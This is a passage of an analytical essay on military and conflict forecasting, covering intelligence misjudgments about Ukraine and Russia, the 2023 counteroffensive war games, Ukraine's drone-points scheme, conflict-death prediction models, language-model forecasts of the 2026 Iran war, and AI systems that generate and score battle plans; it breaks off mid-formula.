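An analyst who reports only the 88% hides the most important assumption, the 90%. An officer who has spent a year training Ukrainian soldiers can challenge that assumption if the report includes it.

To correct this kind of error, the agencies need evidence that separates armies that will fight from armies that won't. Analysts underestimated the Ukrainians' will to fight but overestimated the Afghans', so assuming more will in every war would have made the Afghan forecast even worse. As King reminded Berrier, witnesses had told senators that the Afghan government would last six months to a year after American troops left, and it fell about two weeks before the troops had finished leaving. Will can also change during a war, for instance if a president stays in the capital or flees.

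Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, told the senators that the National Intelligence Council was reviewing methods for assessing the will and capacity to fight. Berrier said analysts had seen Russia's reforms from the outside but missed the "hollow force" inside, including its lack of experienced sergeants and trained leaders. This was partly a failure to assess capacity, so better estimates of Ukrainian will would not have been enough to correct the forecasts.

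### The Russians' own forecast

Russia's leaders also expected Ukraine to collapse, and they based their plan on that expectation. *Russia's War in Ukraine*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes how they hid the plan even from their foreign minister and from commanders on exercise in Belarus, who did not know they would lead an invasion. This secrecy left no opportunity for others to criticise the plan. The book quotes an earlier study that found no sign that Russian planners had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong. RAND's wargamers, looking back at their earlier games, concluded that the Russian force was not organised or prepared for determined resistance.

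This gave Western analysts a defence, because they had expected Russia to invade according to its own doctrine and it did not. A War on the Rocks account of a discussion among analysts calls the initial plan lunacy, because it ignored Russian doctrine and had no single overall commander. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) argues that any explanation should begin with Moscow's political assumptions, and warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian military power.

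Cohen and O'Brien reply that a better plan would not have fixed Russia's poor logistics, or the tactics that exposed its armoured columns to ambushes by light infantry. They also found no evidence that Russia's generals had objected to attacking in so many places at once. The Russians did advance faster in the south, so a more concentrated invasion might have done better, but this can't be tested.

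Cohen and O'Brien are more convincing when they criticize the analysts' confidence. If the outcome depended on which plan Moscow chose, a careful forecaster would have lowered the probability of a quick victory to allow for a bad plan. The same objection applies to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), which responded to the review by stressing that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is true, but the forecasts of early 2022 rarely reflected this uncertainty.

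### The war games of 2023

In its 2023 counteroffensive, Ukraine hoped to drive south to the Sea of Azov and cut the Russian army's supply lines. American, British and Ukrainian officers prepared by playing eight tabletop war games. Milley and General Oleksandr Syrsky, who commanded Ukraine's ground forces, attended several of them, according to The Washington Post's *Miscalculations, divisions marked offensive planning by U.S., Ukraine* (2023). The games projected that Ukrainian forces would reach the sea in 60 to 90 days, and reportedly projected casualties of up to 30 or 40%.

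The Post's article, as quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, said that they could do this "in the best case". Later accounts often dropped that qualification. Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine’s counteroffensive failed* (2023), for example, contrasts the real advance with the "wargamed Azov Sea advance". The planners may have dropped it too. The Post's second article, *In Ukraine, a war of incremental gains as counteroffensive stalls*, describes an offensive designed to reach the sea in two to three months, which means that the plan used the best case as its timetable.

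The attack began on the night of 7 June. Ukraine's 47th Mechanized Brigade, equipped with American armoured vehicles, was supposed to advance almost nine miles in 24 hours and reach the village of Robotyne. The minefields were much denser than it expected. Russian missiles hit vehicles in the cleared lanes, and other vehicles hit mines as they swerved around them. On the fourth day General Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's top commander, paused the assaults and decided to send soldiers forward on foot in groups of about ten. The brigade claimed Robotyne on 28 August, 82 days after it set out. In nearly six months the Ukrainians advanced about 12 miles and did not reach the sea.

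### Did the forecast fail, or did Ukraine change the plan?

American officials blamed Ukraine for departing from their advice, which differed from what Ukraine did in at least three ways.

| | American advice | What Ukraine did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-April | 7 June |
| Direction | Mass forces at one point in the south | Attack in two places in the south and one in the east |
| Method | Massed armoured attack with artillery | The same at first, then small groups on foot |

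Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked his Ukrainian counterpart on 15 June why the troops weren't using Western mine-clearing equipment or smoke, the Post reports. American officers also thought the Ukrainians relied too heavily on drones, which could not detect buried mines, and should have sent more scouts on foot.

The Ukrainians answered that Russia had damaged or destroyed about 60% of their mine-clearing equipment in the first days. They had almost no air support, which an American army would have insisted on, and drones could now find and destroy vehicles that gathered for an attack. They delayed the offensive because they wanted more weapons and training, and they feared that massing troops in the south would let Russia advance in the east. Kyiv Post instead criticizes Ukraine's command for giving the assault to newly formed brigades. About 70% of the soldiers in the 47th Brigade had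 never been in combat.

The forecast for a concentrated attack in April can't be checked, because no such attack took place. The delay gave Russia seven more weeks to prepare, but an April attack would have used even less experienced troops. The armoured assault was partly tested, because for four days the Ukrainians used roughly the method the Americans recommended. It went badly from the first night, before Zaluzhny changed anything. One captured map showed more than 20,000 mines in an area about four miles by four miles. Concentrating the brigades might have helped them break through, but it would also have put more vehicles in the same few lanes.

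Planners could have determined beforehand whether Zaluzhny would keep attacking if reaching the sea meant losing the forecast 30 to 40% of Ukraine's attacking force. Ukraine had already suffered as many as 130,000 dead and wounded, by Western estimates, and could not easily replace the equipment. The games therefore depended on an ally's willingness to fight in a particular way, which Zaluzhny abandoned within a week.

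A conditional forecast is of little use without the chance that its conditions will hold. Suppose an offensive has a 90% chance of success if it starts on time, concentrates its forces, has well-trained troops, meets the expected defences and continues despite heavy losses. If each of these five conditions has an independent 80% chance of holding, all five hold only 33% of the time, and the chance of succeeding as planned is about 29%. A commander who would order the attack based on the 90% figure alone might postpone it or prepare a second plan after also seeing the 29%.

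### Points for confirmed kills

By the end of 2023, Ukrainian officials considered drones the main reason neither army could gain much ground. Late in 2024, Ukraine's digital ministry began giving drone units points for the targets they hit. A unit uploads its footage to Delta, the military's network for sharing battlefield information, and receives points after verification, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. It can spend the points on drones, ground robots or jamming equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. Over 400 units have used the updated scheme and have ordered more than 500,000 drones with points, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

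Illia Kabachynskyi, also at UNITED24 Media, lists the values at launch. The later values below come from NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* and from Janes, a defence publisher that interviewed Brave1's director.

| Target | Points at launch | Later points |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier wounded | – | 8 |
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 |
| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 | 20 |
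| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Mobile rocket system destroyed | Up to 50 | – |

Published point values differ. In August 2025, DroneXL (2025) reported only 8 points for a tank but 25 for killing a drone pilot. Officials change the values as the war changes, so some of the differences may reflect these updates.

The changes give units more reason than before to attack infantry instead of searching for a tank. At launch, a destroyed tank earned as much as almost seven dead soldiers, but under the later values it earned as much as about three. Each value also implies a forecast, for instance that killing a drone pilot helps Ukraine more than killing a rifleman does. Counting the pilots killed can't test that forecast.

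*Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) describes how officials have used the point values to steer units along the whole front toward harder and more important targets. Officials have also extended the scheme to snipers and small air-defence teams, UNN reports, and to reconnaissance, supply and evacuation, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. This makes sense, because units that earn points only for kills may neglect other work. A drone commander quoted in *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* said that his crews compete with each other, but that when the Russians launch an offensive they stop competing and do whatever best protects Ukrainian lives. His account is encouraging, but he benefits from the scheme, so he is not the best judge of it.

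The scheme has a deliberate feedback loop. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Brave1's head told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sending drones to successful units can be efficient, since they are often where the Russians are attacking. But two equally skilled units can earn very different amounts if one faces more Russians. A unit whose defences discourage attacks would earn little. Ordinary state supplies continue alongside the points, so no unit has to depend on its score.

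False reporting is much harder than it was in Vietnam, where an officer could invent a body count over the radio. But two units may still film the same casualty, a wounded man may look dead, and a drone can't see who dies inside a bunker. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says the true toll is higher than the count because the count includes only losses verified in Delta (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*).

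Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, says the data gives Ukraine a better grasp of "the mathematics of war". The data can show which targets units hit and where. But units earn points for hits, so they have little reason to upload footage of misses. An AI model trained only on successful strikes could learn to recognize a hit, but not to estimate how often attacks succeed, which is necessary for forecasting a battle.

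### From losses to victory

Fedorov is now defence minister. In early 2026 his ministry set a goal of gradually raising verified Russian losses to 50,000 a month, according to Channel 24's *Ціна війни для росіян стає захмарною* (2026). Verified losses were just over 26,000 in February, and October's total had passed 49,000 by the 29th.

Russian losses rose again in November. Ukraine's General Staff put them at 68,104, though EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) notes that the General Staff's bulletins don't give the number of deaths. i24NEWS's *Nearly 70,000 Russian troops killed or seriously wounded in November* (2026) cites a Western government assessment, reported by Bloomberg, with almost the same number, the highest for any month of the full-scale war. The assessment projects about 500,000 killed or seriously wounded over the year.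 The close match makes the size of the losses more believable, but the two estimates may count different injuries, and the Western government may have relied partly on Ukrainian data.

Even if every number is right, Ukraine has to predict how Russia will respond. A Western official told Bloomberg that some governments, including Ukraine's, believe Russia would need a broader mobilisation to replace soldiers at November's rate. This is a new version of the crossover point. But Russia could also attack less often and lose fewer men, let its army shrink and keep fighting, or negotiate. These responses have very different consequences for Ukraine, and the 50,000 target doesn't include a probability for any of them.

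In July Fedorov announced a second target of killing 200 Russians for every square kilometre they take, according to Channel 24's *Стремимся достичь показателя в 200 уничтоженных оккупантов на квадратный километр* (2026). This is closer to what Ukraine wants, because it compares Russia's losses with the ground it gains. By late November a commentator in Charter 97's *Черный ноябрь для армии Путина* (2026) put the ratio at 752, apparently per square kilometre, but this seems to count all losses, not only deaths. With 55,629 losses by then, it implies that Russia had taken about 74 square kilometres. The ratio would have doubled if Russia had taken half as much ground with the same losses. If Russia had taken no ground, the ratio would be undefined, even though that would be the best result for Ukraine.

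CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* avoids that problem by tracking casualties, the speed of advance and captured territory separately. These measures can show whether heavier losses are slowing the Russian army, but not when the losses would persuade its government to stop. Strachan calls attrition a means to exhaust the enemy or to make room for manoeuvre. To test the 50,000 target, the ministry would have to write down which of these results it expects, how likely it is and by what date. Otherwise the target's supporters could treat a Russian mobilisation as proof that the losses are hurting Russia, and the absence of one as proof that Russia is running out of men.

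## Language models forecasting armed conflict, including the 2026 Iran war

Some AI systems now give numerical forecasts of armed conflict before the events, so outsiders can check how accurate they are. The officials who expected Kyiv to fall within days rarely gave numbers. Statistical models forecast how many people will die in a conflict each month, and language models forecast events such as another country joining a war.

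### Forecasting monthly deaths

Researchers in Oslo and Uppsala run VIEWS, a system that predicts how many people will die each month in conflicts that involve a government. It makes forecasts for every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for each square of land about 55 kilometres wide. Governments and international organisations want such forecasts to help them prevent violence or, more realistically, prepare for its effects.

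*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that drew 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams forecast deaths for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. The organisers planned to score these forecasts as the actual death tolls became known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries. Because one year is a small test, the teams also used earlier data to forecast each year from 2018 to 2023. Another entry, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), used information on past conflict, natural resources, population and climate. One team added topics from more than six million newspaper articles.

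For each place and month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls. If 50 out of 1,000 are above 100, the forecast gives a 5% chance of more than 100 deaths. A single expected number would not show that risk, and the same is true when officers estimate civilian deaths from an air strike with one number.

The main score is the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

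Here *F(x)* is the forecast probability that the toll will be *x* or lower, *y* is the actual toll, and the bracket equals 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold ("at most 10 deaths", "at most 11"). Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the actual toll.

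Suppose a country has an 80% chance of no deaths next month and a 20% chance of 100.

| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 100 die | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 0, 20% chance of 100 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 20 (the average toll) | 20 | 80 | 32 |

The honest forecast scores best, but a forecast of zero scores fairly close to it while giving no warning. Among single-number forecasts, zero scores better than the true average.

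### Why predicting zero looks accurate

VIEWS shows no deaths from this kind of conflict in 87% of its monthly records for countries and 99% of those for grid squares. A model that always predicts zero is therefore usually right. Hegre and colleagues scored this model and other simple rules on the main metric for countries.

| Rule | Average, 2018–2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict zero everywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
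| Repeat the last known month | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| Use the country's past 12 months as the range of possible tolls | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Draw tolls at random from any country over the past 20 years | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

A forecast of zero is wrong by exactly the number of deaths, so its average error equals the average toll, about 57 deaths per country per month. The best rule's average error was only 13% lower, and in 2022 it did worse than predicting zero. Repeating the last known month gave an average error of 679 in 2023, when the average toll was 54. That rule predicted far too many deaths because it used the toll from October 2022, an exceptionally violent month, as its forecast for every month of 2023.

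A few very large wars dominate these averages. Another of the competition's measures depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the range containing the actual toll. On that measure, the 12-month rule scores 0.65 and the zero forecast 1.59 (lower is better), so the rule is much more informative about ordinary months than the first comparison suggests. But for grid squares, no simple rule beat the zero forecast on the main score.

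Complex models have often failed to beat simple rules too. In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams forecast changes in the number of deaths, and most of their models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Even the sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

Newer models have improved on VIEWS. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantially more accurate forecasts than VIEWS for one to twelve months ahead. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) forecasts deaths by finding past conflicts that spread in a similar pattern. On the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 grid squares and Schincariol's model in 8, while the actual number of such squares was 7. In both papers, the developers evaluated their own models. Beating VIEWS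 also doesn't show that a model can predict the start of a war in a place at peace, which is the hardest case and the one where a warning would be most valuable.

### Five language models and the Iran war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested language models on the US-Israeli war on Iran during the war itself. They chose 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first strikes, and 6 March. For each moment they collected articles from 12 news outlets, 158 at the start and 1,787 by the end, and gave the models the most recent ones, up to about 120,000 tokens (word fragments). They then asked the models for probabilities on 42 questions with checkable answers, three to five at each moment. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, all of which had finished training before the war.

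The researchers counted an event as having happened if it occurred by the time they wrote the paper, so every question had at least a week to resolve. They scored each forecast as one minus its distance from the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

| Theme | One of the questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | Is Iran likely to retaliate militarily? | 0.74 |
| Spread and escalation | Is the United Kingdom likely to become directly involved? | 0.67 |
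| Economic effects | Are global gas prices likely to rise significantly? | 0.79 |
| Political signals | Could Iran begin pursuing ceasefire negotiations? | 0.67 |
| All 42 questions | | 0.72 |

An average score of 0.72 means the forecasts were off by 28 percentage points on average. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.50. The study did not test human forecasters on the questions, so it can't show whether an intelligence analyst would have done better.

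Some of the forecasts were good. On 27 February all five models gave at least a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran. Several also predicted that the new war, unlike the 12-day war of the previous June, would not stay limited. But because Li and colleagues asked each question separately, a model's answers could conflict. GPT-5.4 gave a 75% chance of American strikes and a 60% chance that Washington would prioritise sanctions or diplomacy over military action. Both could happen if the strikes came much later, but a commander who saw only one of these answers would get a very different picture depending on which one it was.

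The models could also give too much weight to what politicians said. Gemini put the chance of direct British involvement at 65%, citing opposition politicians who wanted Britain to join the attack. Claude put it at 18%, citing the lack of Royal Navy warships in the Gulf. Britain stayed out during the test period. After the damage to Iran's Natanz nuclear site, the models gave an average chance of 82% that Iran would withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. Iran had not done so by the time the researchers finished.

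Li and colleagues also asked the models five open questions at every moment, including how and when the war would end. Before the strikes, every model predicted a fairly quick settlement. GPT-5.4, for example, predicted a narrow nuclear deal mediated by Oman. Once the bombing began, the models predicted that it would force Iran to negotiate. After attacks on energy facilities and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, they predicted instead that both sides would stop from exhaustion. By 6 March they mostly forecast a fragile pause in four to eight weeks and a lasting settlement only after months or years.

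It is reasonable to revise a forecast when the news changes, but if a forecaster's revisions usually go in the same direction, the early forecasts were biased. In this case, the models kept revising towards a longer and messier war. One war isn't enough to tell whether the models usually do this or the news was surprising. The researchers saved all the answers, so others can score the longer-range forecasts and compare them with forecasts of other wars.

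### A score that rewards overconfidence

Li and colleagues call their score a measure of "calibration consistency", but it does not measure calibration. It is one minus the mean absolute error, and a forecaster can improve it by exaggerating. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected absolute error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

When *q* is above 50%, this falls as *p* rises, so the best report is 100%. The table shows the result for an event with a true chance of 70%.

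| Reported chance | Expected absolute error | Expected score in the Iran study (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The honest forecaster has a worse absolute error than the overconfident one but a better Brier score. The same property of absolute error made zero the best single-number forecast of deaths in the earlier example.

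This substantially affects the Iran results. The paper's appendix gives a score for every question, which is enough to calculate approximate Brier scores and to test the effect of rounding all of a model's forecasts to 0% or 100%.

| Model | Score in the Iran study | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, actual forecasts | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rounded to 0% or 100% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
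| GPT-5.4, actual forecasts | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4, rounded to 0% or 100% | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Rounding removes all the uncertainty from the models' forecasts, yet it raises both models' scores. It also halves the gap between them, because GPT-5.4 scored low partly for giving more cautious numbers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the score and warn against using it to rank models. An army that used the score to train a model or choose one to buy would be selecting for overconfidence.

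The Brier scores are better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, so the forecasts contained information. But some questions are hard to score with any metric. The answer to "Could nuclear weapons be used as part of the conflict?" is arguably yes whatever happens, because the question is about a possibility. An event that had not occurred by mid-March counted as a "no", even if it happened in April. All 42 questions also concern one war, so a model that correctly predicted a large war would do well on many of them.

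### When the answer leaks into the test

A forecasting test is only fair if the forecaster can't know the outcome. This is hard to ensure with language models, because a model trained on text from 2024 may remember how a battle in 2023 ended. Li and colleagues cite research that found that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. They also cite audits that found leaked material in popular question-answering tests at levels from 1% to 45%.

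Li and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing a war that began after the models' training, but the articles they gave the models seem to have contained later news. On 28 February, they asked whether Iran was likely to retaliate for the first strikes. Claude gave a 95% chance and said Iran had already attacked American bases in five countries with missiles and appointed Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. The study's timeline dates his appointment to 3 March. A plausible explanation is that news outlets updated some articles after publishing them, and the researchers collected the updated text under the original date. The other four models described retaliation as still to come, so the leak may have affected only some of the forecasts.

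Hindsight can also influence which questions people ask. The researchers chose the 11 moments partly by asking five people in the Middle East which events they remembered most vividly. Someone who knows that Iran attacked the Gulf states is more likely to think of asking whether it would. If too many of the questions are about things that happened, a model that tends to answer "yes" will look better than it is.

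The surest protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers, as the VIEWS competition did.

### How AI compares with expert forecasters

ForecastBench tests language models only on questions whose answers are not yet known. Li and colleagues recount that the models did substantially worse on it than expert human forecasters in 2024, but that result is now out of date.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that did best on the other questions.

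The professionals won by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point win to a 2.37-point loss. They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, trailing by 20 points corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the other team did, and trailing by 1.25 points to about 1% less.

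A difference this small could be due to chance, though 99 questions are too few to show that the two teams were equal. But individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot. Developers have gained access to stronger models since April, so the best bots may well have caught up by now.

The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, ran several news searches at once, had language models read the web pages that would settle each question, and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered 65 simpler bots, which gave different models the same instructions, and none of them reached the top ten. An army that wanted forecasts of this quality would therefore need a good system for finding evidence as well as a good model.

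Only some of the questions were about geopolitics. Others were about topics such as how many cars Tesla would deliver, so a high average across all of them is weak evidence of how well the bots would forecast a war in a country that few journalists visit.

### Wars that the models know less about

Language models learn from written text, which covers some wars far more than others. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared the number of English-language news articles per recorded conflict event in 22 countries. The ratio was 63.9 in Israel and 0.29 in Myanmar.

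Nemkova gave two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked whether deaths would rise to more than 130% of their recent level. This happened in 132 of the 660 test cases. Nemkova scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that were right) with recall (the share of escalations that the forecaster caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

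A perfect forecaster has an F1 score of 1. Someone who always predicts escalation has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, which gives an F1 of 0.333.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always predict escalation | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.333 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 0.374 |
| Simple statistical model with 11 inputs on recent violence | 0.402 |
| Llama, with three months of event counts | 0.252 |
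| GPT-4o, with three months of event counts | 0.168 |

In the seven countries with the least coverage relative to their level of violence, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In the four countries with the most relative coverage, GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases and missed the five escalations that occurred. It was still right 96% of the time because escalation was rare in those countries, just as a forecast of zero deaths is usually right because most cases have no deaths.

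Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into categories instead of forecasting changes within them. The results support this, but they don't show that thin news coverage caused it. Llama also predicted escalation in all 30 cases from Israel, the country with the most coverage, and in all 30 from Ukraine. It seems to have answered "yes" for most countries with a well-known war, regardless of how much news coverage they had.

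The comparison with the statistical model is also uneven, because that model had figures for the latest 30 days of violence, while the language models in the main test had no recent data. Nobody can tell from a country's name whether fighting there is getting worse. More worryingly, the language models did worse when Nemkova added event counts, though even those counts left out deaths and stopped before the 30 days began.

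### Does it help to make a model reflect?

*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested whether language models forecast better when asked to reconsider, using 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The language models received 60 days of conflict data, economic indicators and the predictions of two statistical models. They then predicted whether deaths in the next 14 days would exceed 130% of the recent level, which happened in 65 cases. The results for Llama were as follows.

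| What the model did after its first forecast | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.278 |
| Reflected freely | 0.297 |
| Answered five set questions about the evidence | 0.296 |
| Also named its type of uncertainty, but always took the same next step | 0.304 |
| Took the next step for a type of uncertainty chosen at random | 0.338 |
| Took the next step for the type of uncertainty it had named | 0.379 |

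In the last version, a model that detected conflicting sources would compare them one by one, while a model that detected poor data would give less weight to the unreliable parts. Nemkova and Indukuri infer that reflection helps when the type of doubt determines what the model does next, and that naming the doubt alone does not help.

The evidence for this is weak. The gain from the first version to the last was 0.101 (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.185), but it was not significant in a second statistical test. The difference between the last two versions could easily be chance, and with GPT-4o the random version did slightly better. The gains also did not carry over to 12 other countries, where the full method scored 0.280, ordinary reflection 0.290 and no reflection 0.260.

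The results look even weaker when compared with simple rules. Always predicting escalation, which occurred in 21% of cases, would give an F1 of 0.347, better than every version except the last. After the researchers recalibrated the models' stated confidence, all six versions had Brier scores of 0.165 or 0.166. Assigning every case a 21% chance of escalation would also give a score of 0.166 (0.21 × 0.79). The models' confidence was therefore almost no help in distinguishing the cases that escalated from those that didn't. For a commander reading a forecast, a model's careful discussion of its own doubts is not evidence that its final probability is more accurate.

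### From wars to single battles

Commanders most need a forecast of the losses and success to expect from a particular plan, and none of these tests measured that. VIEWS adds up a month's deaths on all sides, whatever commanders decide. The Iran questions covered whether the war would spread or gas prices would rise. A model could answer all of them well and still be unable to predict whether an attack on one town would kill 50 people or 500.

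The Iran forecasts relied on news reports that anyone could read, but the facts that decide a battle, such as where the mines are or how much ammunition a unit has left, are usually secret. A model trained on public text will have had few examples of them to learn from. The enemy also tries to make the available evidence misleading, whereas Tesla had no reason to deceive the Metaculus bots about its deliveries. If the enemy learned which signs a model relied on, it could fake them, for instance by making a strong position look abandoned.

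Some of the skill might carry over, because forecasters of any subject have to weigh conflicting reports and start from how often similar events have happened. The models scored higher on economic questions than on political ones, which suggests that AI might forecast an army's fuel needs better than an enemy's will to fight. But this evidence is weak because it covers only four themes from one war, and the economic questions may have been easier.

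The direct way to test a model's forecasts would be to score them against real operations, but armies don't fight enough similar battles to do this quickly. Ten assaults are too few to test a forecast of a 70% chance of success. Even if the forecast is right, the share of 100 assaults that succeed could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. An army that carried out ten comparable assaults a year would need a decade to reach 100, and by then it would be using different weapons and a different model.

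## AI systems that generate and score battle plans

A computer can simulate a battle a hundred times, though an army cannot refight the real one to test a forecast. Several military systems now generate candidate plans and score each one with a simulation or a language model. Each score is a forecast of how the battle would go if that plan were used.

### WarMatrix

The US Air Force's main system of this kind is WarMatrix. According to the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, a briefing on the project, a traditional war game takes 12 to 18 months, relies on people's judgment and has no connection to the service's simulations. WarMatrix is supposed to provide that connection. Its main parts are:

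- a database of 22,000 platforms, such as ships and aircraft
- a screen on which players position their forces and give orders in ordinary language
- language models that help with research, planning and analysis
- a generator of courses of action that uses game theory and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error
- AFSIM, a simulation that determines the result of every engagement

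AFSIM represents aircraft, ships, radars and missiles individually. It moves them through the scenario, works out which sensors detect which targets, and calculates whether each weapon hits. Engineers can use flight tests to check some of this, such as a missile's range, but not to check when an enemy commander would retreat.

The Air Force first used WarMatrix in GE 26, a two-week war game in Alexandria, Virginia, that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part and played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of fighting. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes human judgment as central to planning and adjudication. According to the briefing, AFSIM determines the outcome of every engagement. Both accounts can be true if AFSIM determines which aircraft survive and people then decide what the losses mean for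 the campaign.

The briefing's main result is that more than 150 users cut the time needed to develop war games and operational plans by 70 to 80%. If that reduction applied to the whole 12 to 18 months a game takes, a game would take about two and a half to five and a half months. This would be valuable because one play of a game is weak evidence, and a faster system lets a staff play it again. But the figure doesn't measure how accurate the results are.

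Neither Air Force document compares WarMatrix's predicted outcomes with those of real battles or live exercises. The briefing calls the adjudication "physics backed", which describes how the software reaches a result but not how often the result is right. The lack of such comparisons has been a weakness of combat models for decades, as Davis and Blumenthal complained in 1991.

The Air Force's roadmap runs to fiscal year 2032 and includes AI-generated courses of action and games between a user and an AI. It also lists logistics, submarines and land forces as development work, so early versions may represent them only roughly. CAPE, the Pentagon office descended from Enthoven's Systems Analysis office, had not yet decided on a next-generation war game.

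### What other systems have measured

In the Air Force's DASH experiments, companies' software and human staffs generated options for striking targets. In the second experiment, in 2025, people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* takes these figures from a speech by Major General Robert Claude, who added that not all of the AI's plans were viable. The article's claim that AI was 400 times faster is based on the number of plans produced per second.

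The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, was more enthusiastic. It reported that two companies had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as humans. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the general's caution with an Air Force press release from a few days earlier.

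An officer who spent one minute checking each of 6,000 solutions would need 100 hours. If 70% were valid, the other 1,800 would be useless or dangerous. Software that produces plans faster than people can check them therefore needs an automatic check, and the quality of that check may matter more than how fast the software produces plans.

The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports that in its third experiment, people took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and only 48% of their options were viable. Machines took less than a minute, and the best machine solutions were 97% viable. The gap is large, but it is between the best machine results and typical human ones. A side can also lose the battle with a viable plan, one that gives every aircraft enough fuel and time.

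The table compares these systems with three others. COA-GPT was a US Army research prototype from 2024 in which a language model wrote the plans. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose the company Scale AI in March 2025 for Thunderforge, a planning project. GenWar comes from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University.

| System | What it predicts or proposes | What decides the outcome | What was measured |
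|---|---|---|---|
| WarMatrix | Results of engagements in a campaign | AFSIM, with people overseeing the game | Time to develop games and plans |
| DASH | Options for striking targets | A check of whether each option is viable | Speed, number of options, viability |
| COA-GPT | Results of plans written by a language model | A modified version of the video game StarCraft II | Speed, and results within the game |
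| Thunderforge | Likely results of a headquarters' plans | Simulations linked to AI agents | Announced with goals, not results |
| GenWar | How a crisis or battle might develop | Physics-based models, including AFSIM, with AI or human players | Promoted mainly for faster games |

These measurements can help a buyer choose software that saves time, but none of them is a Brier score, which would measure the accuracy of probability forecasts about battles. A plan that wins in StarCraft II succeeds under rules that the designers wrote to make a good game.

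### The best-looking plan of a thousand

When a commander picks the plan with the highest estimated chance of success from many candidates, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the model's forecasts have no overall bias. Suppose that every plan has a true 50% chance of success, and that the model's estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points and are too high as often as too low. Because the plans are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is the one with the largest upward error.

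For *N* plans with a true chance *p* and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation *σ*, the expected estimate for the best-looking plan is

p + σ × m(N)

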